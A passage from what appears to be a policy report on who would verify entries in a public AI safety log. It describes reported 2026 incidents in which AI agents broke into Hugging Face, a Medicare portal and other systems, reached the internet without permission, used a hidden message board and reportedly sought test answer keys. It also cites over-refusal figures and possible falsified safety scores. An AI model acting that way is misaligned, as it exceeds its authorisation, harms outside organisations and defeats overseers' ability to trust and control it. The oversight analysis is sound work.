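Grok Code Fast 1 stood out because its published score was above the limit. If the published score had been 45%, nobody would have had a contradiction between the score and the framework to report. Someone suspicious could still have rerun MASK, since the model was on sale and the test is public. But nobody outside the company could rerun a secret test of weapons knowledge, or any test of a model that only the developer's staff can use. If the sample entry about model M relied on such a test, readers could not tell a true score of 31% from an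 invented one.

A result can also be wrong without anyone inventing it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. If Anthropic had found that a model was dangerous, it could have had to slow down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if a company did give itself the benefit of the doubt on a close call, its published conclusion would look much the same as one reached without pressure.

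Specialists can go a little further and check whether a reported result supports the developer's conclusion. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman published a post titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". Such checks can reveal a weak test or a careless inference, but they are less likely to reveal a false result, because a developer could pair an invented score with a sound argument.

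Public documents still make some lies harder to sustain. A developer that reported a false score for one model would have to keep it consistent with the system card, the scores of later models, and whatever customers and outside testers discovered. A more detailed log would give readers more chances to find a mismatch. Outsiders caught WoSign backdating certificates in roughly this way. But WoSign had to fit its false dates into records that other parties also kept, while an AI developer produces most of the evidence about its unreleased models itself.

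### How long do the readers keep going?

Stein-Perlman's website, AI Lab Watch, shows the risk of relying on one person. He launched it in 2024 without funding or an organisation behind it. The site graded seven AI companies on areas such as safety research, security and testing for dangerous capabilities. Its final scores were mostly very low. The best company got 70% for safety research, but none got more than 8% for preparing for models that might scheme against their developers.

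In May 2025 Stein-Perlman announced a second site, about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he called it "approximately the only analysis of companies' model evals, as far as I know". A notice on AI Lab Watch says he has not maintained the site since September 2025 and may return to it or hand it to someone else.

Stein-Perlman did not give a reason in the notice. On his forum profile, he describes his current work as research on priorities for philanthropists who care about the long-term future. He may have left because he thought the new work was more useful, rather than because nobody paid him to run the site.

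Stein-Perlman's newsletter stopped at the same time, after 20 issues. Months later, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, *AI Lab Watch*, still described it as active and weekly. Stein-Perlman had posted a notice on his website, but a reader of an AI safety log might stop without telling anyone.

The academic projects involve more people but have trouble keeping up with new releases. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. The audit of chain-of-thought disclosures, first published in July 2026, covered system cards published up to May. By September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and the audit needed updating. Academic readers can help track whether developers' habits are improving, but they would often be too late to stop a particular release.

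Academics who do this work also change projects and jobs. Jacob Davies did his part of the chain-of-thought work during a fellowship, and by the second version Theo Bearman had replaced Oliver Guest as his co-author. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this and explained that they had already finalised the scores and that another team member had reviewed Klyman's work. They handled the conflict properly, but it is likely to recur because developers want to hire the people best able to judge their safety documents.

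Zhu has published the data behind *Silent Revision* and promised to correct errors and track new versions. That should make it easier for someone else to continue the work if Zhu stops. But researchers get much more credit for measuring something first than for updating the same table every year.

The Midas Project is a standing organisation, so it may last longer than a single paper or a personal website. However, to protect its independence, it refuses donations from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders, which rules out some of the richest potential donors. One supporter's online appeal for the group and another charity had raised $490 from five people. A single appeal is weak evidence of the group's total budget, but donations on that scale would not pay for a specialist's time.

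OpenAI has also subpoenaed the group. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had demanded all the group's communications with journalists, among others. Encode had received a nearly identical subpoena. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said Encode's subpoena was part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

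Whatever OpenAI's motive, responding to a subpoena takes time and may require a lawyer. Watchdog groups already have little to gain from slow, expensive checks. If a group also expected legal bills for criticising a developer, it might skip even the easy ones.

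## Would journalists, rival developers or injured parties notice false entries?

Watchdog groups pay for checks that benefit everyone, but journalists, rival developers and injured parties can keep more of the benefit for themselves. A journalist gets a story, a rival may win customers, and an injured organisation may get compensation. In 2026 several developers' AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems, and how the public found out gives some idea of what these groups notice.

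### How the 2026 incidents came to light

| Incident | How it came to light | Time before the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations, from April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face, from 13 May | OpenAI described part of the activity in August, and an independent researcher found more in September | 15 weeks for the first part, 18 for the rest |
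| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI found it in a review of old test runs, and Australia's prime minister announced it | About 14 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 3 days for the attack, 8 for the culprit |

The breach of Hugging Face became public fastest because the victim noticed it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was.

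OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate odd activity in their own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. By comparing their findings, the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

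Some OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. On 26 May a team noticed an agent using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the staff on call traced a suspicious network scan to a cybersecurity test, but advised that the test could continue. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. If one of them had then signed a log entry stating that OpenAI's tests were properly isolated, the entry would have been false, but the signer might well have believed it.

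The Medicare case went much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported the prime minister's announcement on 23 September.

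OpenAI told the government it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia, which ran the portal, had apparently noticed nothing for almost three months.

Outsiders found other cases. A Reuters story from September, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, describes malicious activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. But OpenAI also disclosed some cases itself, including those involving American government sites, which DiMolfetta (2026) covers in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to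 hack Education website*. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's announcement about misconfigured tests.

These cases are too few and too similar to show how often outsiders find what a developer has missed. Most involve OpenAI, and several emerged when it reviewed its old test runs. They also include only cases that became public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that relays NBC News, says OpenAI had made public 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to California's investigators. If that is right, the public has not heard about roughly two-thirds of them, though some of those may have been minor. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

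An intrusion also leaves evidence on the victim's computers, whereas the evidence behind a test score usually stays with the developer. The incidents are therefore a better guide to whether outsiders would catch a false entry about an accident than to whether they would catch a false score for model M.

### Journalists

Reporters covered the incidents heavily, but mostly worked from other people's documents or findings. When OpenAI published its 37-page technical report in August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) picked out the signs that the company had missed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also looked at what OpenAI had left out, and noted that the company had asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

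Three weeks later, Reuters reported on evidence from before those dates. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found that OpenAI's agents compromised two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI had already reported that an agent used an exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers thought the newly found activity went further. Reuters asked outside experts to review the evidence, and one of them, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne, said it matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity.

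The Australian government released almost 100 pages of documents after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and Information Age put the messages in order. ABC News had separately obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia. Google confirmed an incident of its own after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

Journalists can do a lot to expose false entries even if someone else discovers them first. They can find experts to check a claim and press a company for an answer. An employee might also tell them about a bad result that the developer left out of the log. A public log would make such a leak more newsworthy, because the reporter could compare the missing result with the developer's signed statement.

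Reporters have less reason than the parties in the volunteer's dilemma to leave the work to others. A reporter gains most by being first, so the chance that a competitor will find the same false entry is a reason to hurry. But reporters get very little from accurate entries. Suppose a log grows by 4,000 entries a year, one in a hundred is false, and a reporter recognises one false entry in twenty. A reporter who spent five minutes on each entry would work for more than eight weeks and find two stories. A newspaper might do that once as a special investigation, but probably wouldn't do it every year.

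Attention to the 2026 incidents has lasted surprisingly long. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) appeared four months after the attack, and Information Age published its timeline in December. But new events kept giving reporters reasons to return to the story, including OpenAI's report, the prime minister's announcement and California's lawsuit. An ordinary entry about a test that went well would give them no such reason.

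### Rival developers

A rival developer has staff who know how to test models, and it probably tests competitors' products anyway to compare them with its own. If it found that another company's published safety score was inflated, it could tell customers and perhaps win some of them over. This puts it closer to the position of a domain owner than that of a watchdog group, because it has already done part of the work and would itself benefit from exposing a false entry.

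OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rival developers can test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

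Anthropic and OpenAI both published results unflattering to themselves, which is encouraging. But they had agreed to the exercise in advance, and they were looking for weaknesses in each other's models, not checking the accuracy of each other's system cards. It was also a pilot that neither had to repeat. At about the same time, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but a company in a worse dispute might refuse.

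A rival that finds a false entry may still keep quiet about it. Suppose developer B discovers that one of developer A's entries is false. B would gain $20 million in sales if customers believed the accusation, but there is only a one-in-four chance that they would, because B is an interested party. On average, speaking out would bring in $5 million. But A would probably retaliate by going through B's own entries. If A had a 30% chance of finding something that would cost B $20 million, retaliation would cost B $6 million on average, and B would do better to say nothing. If B's records were clean enough to reduce that chance to 5%, the average cost would fall to $1 million and B would do better to speak out.

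These figures are invented, but the problem is probably real. Anthropic announced its own breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face, so neither was well placed to accuse the other of carelessness. No rival developer appears to have exposed any of the incidents described above. Rivals' silence would therefore be poor evidence that an entry was true. A new company that had logged very little itself might be the most willing to accuse others, but it might also have fewer staff to do the testing.

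Developers could avoid some of this hostility by agreeing to check one another's entries routinely. But competition law limits what rivals can agree on, and they might break it by sharing plans for unreleased models or jointly deciding whose model was fit for sale. They might also tacitly agree not to look too hard. A developer that tests a rival's public model on its own initiative has less to worry about.

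American advertising law offers a precedent for using rivals to catch false claims. The federal Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising that costs it sales. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink labelled "Pomegranate Blueberry" that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. The Court reasoned that competitors may notice unfair practices sooner than regulators do, and understand them better. A jury nevertheless sided with Coca-Cola in 2016.

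Companies can also complain about a competitor's advertising to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body in the advertising industry. The advertiser then has to provide evidence for its claim. It can submit trade secrets to the division without showing them to the company that complained. If the advertiser refuses to cooperate, the division can refer it to the Federal Trade Commission.

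A similar arrangement would suit an AI safety log because a rival often can't prove that an entry is false. It may have only the public version of model M and no access to the secret test. But it might be able to explain why a score of 31% is implausible, for instance if its own weaker model scored 45% on similar questions. A neutral body could then ask the developer for the test records and examine them in private. The rival would not have to persuade the public, so its lack of credibility would matter less.

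Such a body would have to guard against complaints meant only to slow a competitor down. The advertising body charges challengers a fee, which discourages the most trivial complaints, but a fee of that size would hardly deter a large AI developer. Rivals would still have little reason to complain about a practice they all shared, such as using weak tests for capability C.

### Parties that each know one fact

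Like domain owners, a few outsiders can check a developer's claims against their own records, but each knows about only one small part of what a developer might log.

Hugging Face had its own record of the July attack, including the credentials it had replaced. If OpenAI had logged an entry on 15 July stating that its tests had affected no outside systems, Hugging Face would have had the evidence to disprove it. But until 20 July, Hugging Face would not have known that the entry concerned it, and would have had to compare its records with the entries of every developer that might have been responsible.

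Modal, a cloud computing company, was quicker to defend itself. The agents had used an application that one of Modal's customers was running on its platform. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), a Modal representative explained that the weakness was in the customer's code and that "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way". OpenAI's technical report a month later made the same distinction and quoted Modal's statement. Modal knew the facts and could have lost customers if people had believed its own security had failed.

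Other accounts of the incident changed too. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes an edit that toned down a claim about the agents' search for answer keys. Dubach argues that such corrections are healthy if they are dated, but not if companies make them silently. An append-only log would prevent silent corrections.

The Medicare case shows that injury alone does not make an organisation alert. Services Australia could have compared its server records with anything OpenAI published about June, but had no reason to look until it read OpenAI's email. Cloudflare also missed Fina's false certificates despite having everything it needed to recognise them. A breached organisation may be even worse placed than a domain owner to notice a false entry, because most of the skills it would need would also have helped it detect the breach.

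Victims that depend on AI developers for business may also have less reason to start a public dispute with one. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said on the day OpenAI came forward that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". OpenAI was one of his company's customers. Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, has since bought Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not respond when Reuters asked about the activity in May. These business ties may not have affected how Hugging Face acted.

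The Australian government, which has more power than most injured parties, did not have this worry. It set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Outside evaluators, by contrast, know what they measured. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. When Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. Epoch ran this test even though OpenAI had paid for the development of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems, and did not accuse OpenAI of lying. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested a preview of o3 on its own reasoning puzzles, said the public model was different from the one it had tested.

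This is probably the best evidence that someone could catch an error in an entry like the one about model M. Epoch had the test, could use the model, and had a reputation to protect, since people would blame FrontierMath if its scores were meaningless. ARC Prize could comment on whether the company had released the same model that ARC Prize had tested. But both groups were checking scores that developers like to advertise, one for maths and one for puzzles. An evaluator that tested whether a model could help with biological weapons might have signed an agreement not to discuss its results.

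METR and Redwood Research had more access when they studied the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they spent six days reconstructing what the agents had done and published their own 91-page analysis. In July, Fortune (2026) had given the popular explanation that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test. METR thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. An evaluator that publishes its own findings can contradict a developer that misquotes it, but OpenAI still chose which dates the evaluators would examine.

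Business customers are harder to judge because none of these cases depended on one. A hospital that buys model M knows when it received the model and how the model behaves in everyday use. If it runs its own copy, it could also compare the file's fingerprint with one in the log. It would have a strong claim against the developer if it relied on a false entry and was harmed as a result. But it is unlikely to test whether M can help someone make a weapon, and a false entry about this might never affect the hospital's work.

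For the sample entry about model M, the parties could check roughly the following:

| Party | What it knows for itself | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | What it measured, and on which version | Whether the developer reported its result correctly |
| Business customer | When it received M and how M behaves in use | Whether the approval came before delivery, and sometimes whether M is the version that the developer tested |
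| Rival developer | Its own results for the public version of M | The score, if the test is public |
| Journalist | What documents and sources reveal | A missing result or a false approval, if an insider talks |
| Breached organisation | What happened on its own systems | Nothing in this entry |

A breached organisation has nothing to check because the sample entry contains no claim about it. A log could attract more readers like Modal if developers had to name the organisations their tests affected, name the outside testers, and say which version of the model each tester received.

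There is good reason not to name everyone immediately, because an entry that identified a breached organisation might attract other attackers before the organisation had fixed the weakness. In its technical report, OpenAI calls one affected service "Organization 1", which protects that company but prevents its other customers from searching for it by name.

A developer could deal with this by sealing the entry. On 12 August, for example, OpenAI could have logged the fingerprint of a statement that named the Medicare portal, with a long random number added so that nobody could work out the name by trying likely ones. Once OpenAI had handed over the statement and the number, Australian officials could have used the log to prove that OpenAI had known about the breach by that date. Without such an entry, they had to rely on OpenAI's own account of when it found out. A developer that wanted to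 hide a breach could still log nothing.

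## How much of the reading could software do?

Most of the readers described so far would gradually stop reading a log that rarely contained anything false. A program costs about the same to run whether or not it finds anything, and it can check an entry within minutes of its arrival. Programs already monitor some public logs reliably, because a simple rule can test the claims in them. Much of an AI safety log would be prose, and language models can now do some of that reading, though they make more mistakes than the rule-based programs do.

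### The simplest automated monitor

The Go team's log of software packages is one of the easiest to monitor, because the only error to look for is a version with two different fingerprints. *sumdbverify*, a program that anyone can run, looks for exactly this. As transparency.dev explains, such a verifier works in four steps:

1. It downloads every entry in the log to a local database.
2. It recomputes the root fingerprint from this copy and checks that it matches the one the log's operator has signed.
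3. It searches the copy for any version with two fingerprints.
4. It keeps asking the log for new entries and repeats the checks.

As with certificates, even someone who cares about only one package needs the whole log. Suppose an intruder has logged a second fingerprint for version 1.4 of that package. A dishonest search service could hide the second fingerprint by returning only the original entry, with a valid proof that it is in the log. The verifier avoids this problem because a copy of the log with an entry missing would produce a different root.

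The Go verifier does not check whether a package's author meant to release it. If a thief takes over an author's account, the false release gets a single, consistent fingerprint like any other. transparency.dev's *Add tamper checking to a package manager* therefore recommends telling authors about each new release, because they can best tell whether it is legitimate.

Andrew Ayer, who helped to expose Fina's errors, has run his own monitor of the Go log since 2020. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes how he extended it to check Go's toolchains, the programs that turn Go code into working software. Whenever a new toolchain appears in the log, his monitor downloads the source code, builds the toolchain and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains released since version 1.21. Google runs the same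 check and publishes the results, but as Ayer points out, this doesn't help anyone who suspects Google.

Ayer's monitor still needed some human attention. Google had built one toolchain with the wrong setting and released another by mistake with an invalid version number, so Ayer had to write an exception for each. Google could also, in theory, send tampered source code to his monitor alone, and that code would match a tampered toolchain. Ayer therefore publishes a fingerprint of the source code his monitor receives, so that other people can compare it with theirs. Anyone who monitors AI developers' documents should do the same, in case a developer shows the monitor a different version from the one others see.

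A program following fixed rules could check any claim in an AI safety log that depends on comparing one recorded value with another. It could confirm that 31% is below 40%, that the approval came before the release, and that every model on sale has an entry for every required test. This would work only if developers filled in standard fields instead of writing paragraphs, and the program could not check whether the 31% was true.

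Rules can also find every edit to a document, but they can't identify the ones that matter. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu examined a small revision of Anthropic's framework for which the company had published a marked-up copy. Of the 15 edits marked, six were editorial, such as a new date, and the other nine made up five material changes. For two of the five, Anthropic published nothing about whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment, so someone had to read the text to find out.

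### How well language models read safety frameworks

Zhu gave much of that reading to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. For each of the 710 commitments, Claude had to record what had happened to it, whether the change was material, and whether the developer had disclosed the change. Claude worked from written rules and had to quote the relevant passages. Checking every quotation ruled out invented text but could not show that the classifications were right.

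Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, including material changes on which Claude had reported low confidence. Zhu changed four of Claude's answers about what had happened to a commitment and 56 of its answers about disclosure. Zhu accepted the other 466 rows after checking 45 of them and changing one.

To see how consistent the process was, Zhu had the same model classify all 710 rows three more times, without access to the earlier answers. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

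α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two coders disagree on 10% of rows where chance would produce disagreement on 50%, alpha is 0.8. By Krippendorff's standard, data with an alpha below 0.667 do not support even tentative conclusions.

The three runs agreed closely on whether a change was material (0.92 to 0.94) and on what had happened to the commitment (0.90 to 0.91). Disclosure was harder:

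| Who agreed with whom about disclosure | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The three runs with each other, all rows | 0.86 |
| The three runs with each other, only rows that needed a choice between disclosed, partly disclosed and undisclosed | 0.76–0.80 |
| The three runs with the answers Zhu had reviewed, all rows | 0.69–0.71 |
| Two other Claude models with Zhu's final answers, a sample of 33 rows that needed the choice | 0.59–0.60 |

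The model's runs agreed with each other more than with Zhu, so Zhu went back to the 249 rows where at least one run had disagreed with the reviewed answers, and had fresh copies of the model classify them again. These two steps changed 125 of the answers about disclosure, mostly from "undisclosed" to "partly disclosed", a label the runs had used much more often than Zhu had. The share of material changes that developers failed to disclose fell from 53% to 30% on the lenient standard, but only from 67% to 64% on the strict one.

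Checking where the model's answers differed helped Zhu find doubtful classifications, and Zhu often switched to the model's answer. But no second person classified the changes independently, so it is unclear how closely the final answers match those other people would give. A watchdog group could probably rely on a similar system to find commitments that had changed. It would need to be more careful about accusing a developer of hiding a change, because that judgement depends heavily on what the reader counts as hiding.

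### Tests on other kinds of document

Lawyers don't always agree about compliance either. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to rate 120 excerpts of technical documentation for compliance with the EU AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three experts rated each excerpt, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ten language models then did the same task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts.

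Some of the models were far too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. When the researchers told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its scores became less accurate overall. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but anyone who uses a model to monitor a log should first find out whether it tends to score too high or too low.

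Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), models scored policy documents on a five-point scale and were off by one to two points on average, perhaps because they had no detailed scoring guide. The researchers recommend using their system only for drafts that a human then reviews. Paying for a specialised product may not help much. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) compared three general assistants with five specialised ones on 110 questions about the AI Act, and found that specialist development did not guarantee better answers.

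Models did better in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which used an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model to grade AI systems' answers in safety tests. The two models agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But Anthropic's model refused to grade 12 of the sampled answers. Such refusals could be a problem for an AI safety log, since entries about biological weapons would be among the most important to check and perhaps the most likely to trigger a refusal.

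The design of the software around the model also matters. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares what scientists said they would do in a study with what they later published. Watchdog groups compare safety frameworks with system cards in much the same way. The paper warns against simply giving both documents to a chatbot. It cites research in which adding or removing a colon in the required answer format changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Asking several questions at once can also let a mistake in one answer affect the next.

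RegCheck therefore has the user choose what to compare, finds the relevant passages with separate software, and uses a language model only to judge whether they match. It shows the user the exact passages behind each judgement. Its makers are still evaluating its accuracy, but the passages would be useful even if the judgements were often wrong, because a person could use them to check each judgement in a minute or two.

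### Testing the model as well as the paperwork

Software can also test a model on the market for changes that the developer has not announced. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AI Watchman that does this. Every two weeks it asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. It then searched the answers for set phrases such as "I can't repeat" to count how often each model refused.

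AI Watchman confirmed OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 refused less than earlier models, and found changes OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose soon afterwards.

The rise for GPT-5 came from just two pages, so it could have been ordinary variation in the model's answers. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of the requests 100 times with GPT-4.1. The model never repeated the page titled "Abortion", openly refusing 88 times, but repeated an unrelated page about skilled workers every time. It also refused 75 times to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements that it had not refused in the regular runs. A single run can miss such refusals, so a monitor of this kind should repeat its tests before anyone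 relies on the results.

The same method could help with an AI safety log. If the developer had logged model M's approval in March and M began to behave differently in June, a monitor could ask why the log had no new entry. The monitor would not know whether the developer had changed the model, its instructions or a separate filter, or whether the change made M more dangerous.

### What false alarms would cost

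Suppose that an AI safety log receives 2,000 entries a year and that 1% of them contain a fault that careful reading could reveal. An automated checker catches 90% of the faulty entries, but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It would then raise 117 alarms:

- 2,000 × 1% = 20 faulty entries, of which it flags 18
- 1,980 sound entries × 5% = 99 false alarms

Only 18 of the 117 alarms, or about 15%, would be real. If a person needed two hours to review each alarm, the year's alarms would take 234 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work, which is 13 hours for each fault found. Reviewing every entry for two hours would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

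The results are sensitive to both error rates:

| Entries with faults | Sound entries flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18 | 99 | 15% | 234 |
| 1% | 1% | 18 | 20 | 48% | 76 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2 | 100 | 2% | 203 |

If developers became more honest, the checker would raise almost as many alarms as before, but nearly all would be false. Reviewers might then start to ignore them, much as Cloudflare never turned on alerts for all its domains because so many of the alerts were irrelevant.

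Even a mediocre checker could make reading worthwhile for a watchdog group, though. In the earlier example, reading an entry cost $1,000 and was worth only $250 on average, because one entry in a hundred was false. If the group read only flagged entries, about 15% of those it read would be false. With the other assumptions unchanged, reading one would be worth $200,000 × 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.5 = $3,750.

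### Lies that fit the other documents

These checks can find only faults that show up in the documents or in the behaviour of a public model. If the developer invented the score of 31% for model M and used the same figure in the log, the system card and its announcements, a checker would find nothing to flag.

The excerpts that Marino and colleagues used show how easy it is to produce convincing paperwork. A cheap language model had made up the AI systems and written the documentation, yet the experts' median rating for plausibility was 4 out of 5, and almost a third of their compliance ratings were the highest possible. The experts judged what the documents described, as the researchers had asked, and a checker that read only a developer's documents would be doing the same.

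Honest developers might also learn to write for the checker. If the code is public, they can run it on a draft and adjust the wording until it flags nothing. This is useful if they fill a gap, but not if they only find a vaguer phrase that passes. Zhu warns of a similar problem with any rule that makes developers list their changes, since they could mark every edit and leave readers to work out which ones are important.

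An append-only log makes this tactic riskier because a developer can test a draft against today's models but not against those that might read the entry in 2030.

### Who made the checking model?

Every model that classified changes for *Silent Revision* was a version of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and Anthropic's framework accounted for 165 of the 392 material changes for which Zhu measured disclosure. Claude showed no obvious bias in Anthropic's favour. On the strict standard, Anthropic failed to disclose 62% of its changes, compared with 66% for the other developers combined. But the true rates may differ between companies, so this comparison could miss a modest bias.

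Even if a developer doesn't deliberately tamper with its model, training might make the model less likely to flag the developer's usual phrases, or more likely to accept the developer's reasoning. Outsiders would find such a bias hard to detect without human readings to compare with the model's.

One answer is to use models from several companies. In the example above, suppose two checkers make independent mistakes and a person reviews an entry only if both flag it. False alarms would fall from 99 to about five, while real alarms would fall only from 18 to 16. The second checker would add nothing if it always made the same mistakes as the first.

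Real models seem to be somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer on standard tests, and that more accurate models tended to share more errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's models also shared some confident mistakes. All four models in the test got the same six of 46 questions wrong.

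Using models from several makers would still protect against a bias that only one of them has, but it would help less with a misleading paragraph that most models misread in the same way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that two models can agree while a specialist disagrees with both. A monitor could partly address this by having people read a random sample of the entries that no model flagged, since otherwise nobody would know what the models were missing.

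Another precaution is to run the checker on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. RegCheck can run this way, entirely on the user's own computer. A company can change a model it hosts without telling anyone, as AI Watchman's results suggest, so a monitor that relied on one might raise more alarms one month for reasons unrelated to the log. With a downloaded model, other people could repeat a check years later and should get much the same result. But some open-weight models also come from developers whose records the log would contain, so a monitor would still have to choose carefully.

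Publishing the checker's code lets outsiders look for mistakes and favouritism, but also helps developers write documents that will pass. A monitor could reduce this conflict by keeping its exact questions secret until it had checked the year's entries. If it put a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions in the log at the start of the year and published the questions at the end, anyone could confirm that it had not changed them to spare or embarrass a particular company.

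## What has kept people reading other public registers, and who paid them?

Even if software did most of the reading, someone would have to pay people every year to review its alarms. Domain owners pay for certificate monitoring to protect themselves, but an AI safety log would have more in common with public registers of company accounts, medical trials and water pollution, where a false or missing entry can harm thousands of people who have never looked at the register. Some of these registers have attracted persistent readers, but in others hardly anyone opens most of the entries.

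### How often people open company accounts

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes companies' annual reports and other filings in a free online database called EDGAR. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counts how often people opened these filings, using EDGAR's server records from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report a total of only 28.4 times on the day of filing and the day after. A few well-known companies probably account for much of that average. The median company's report had nine requests on its filing date, according to an investment commentary that cites the study (Advisor Perspectives, 2018).

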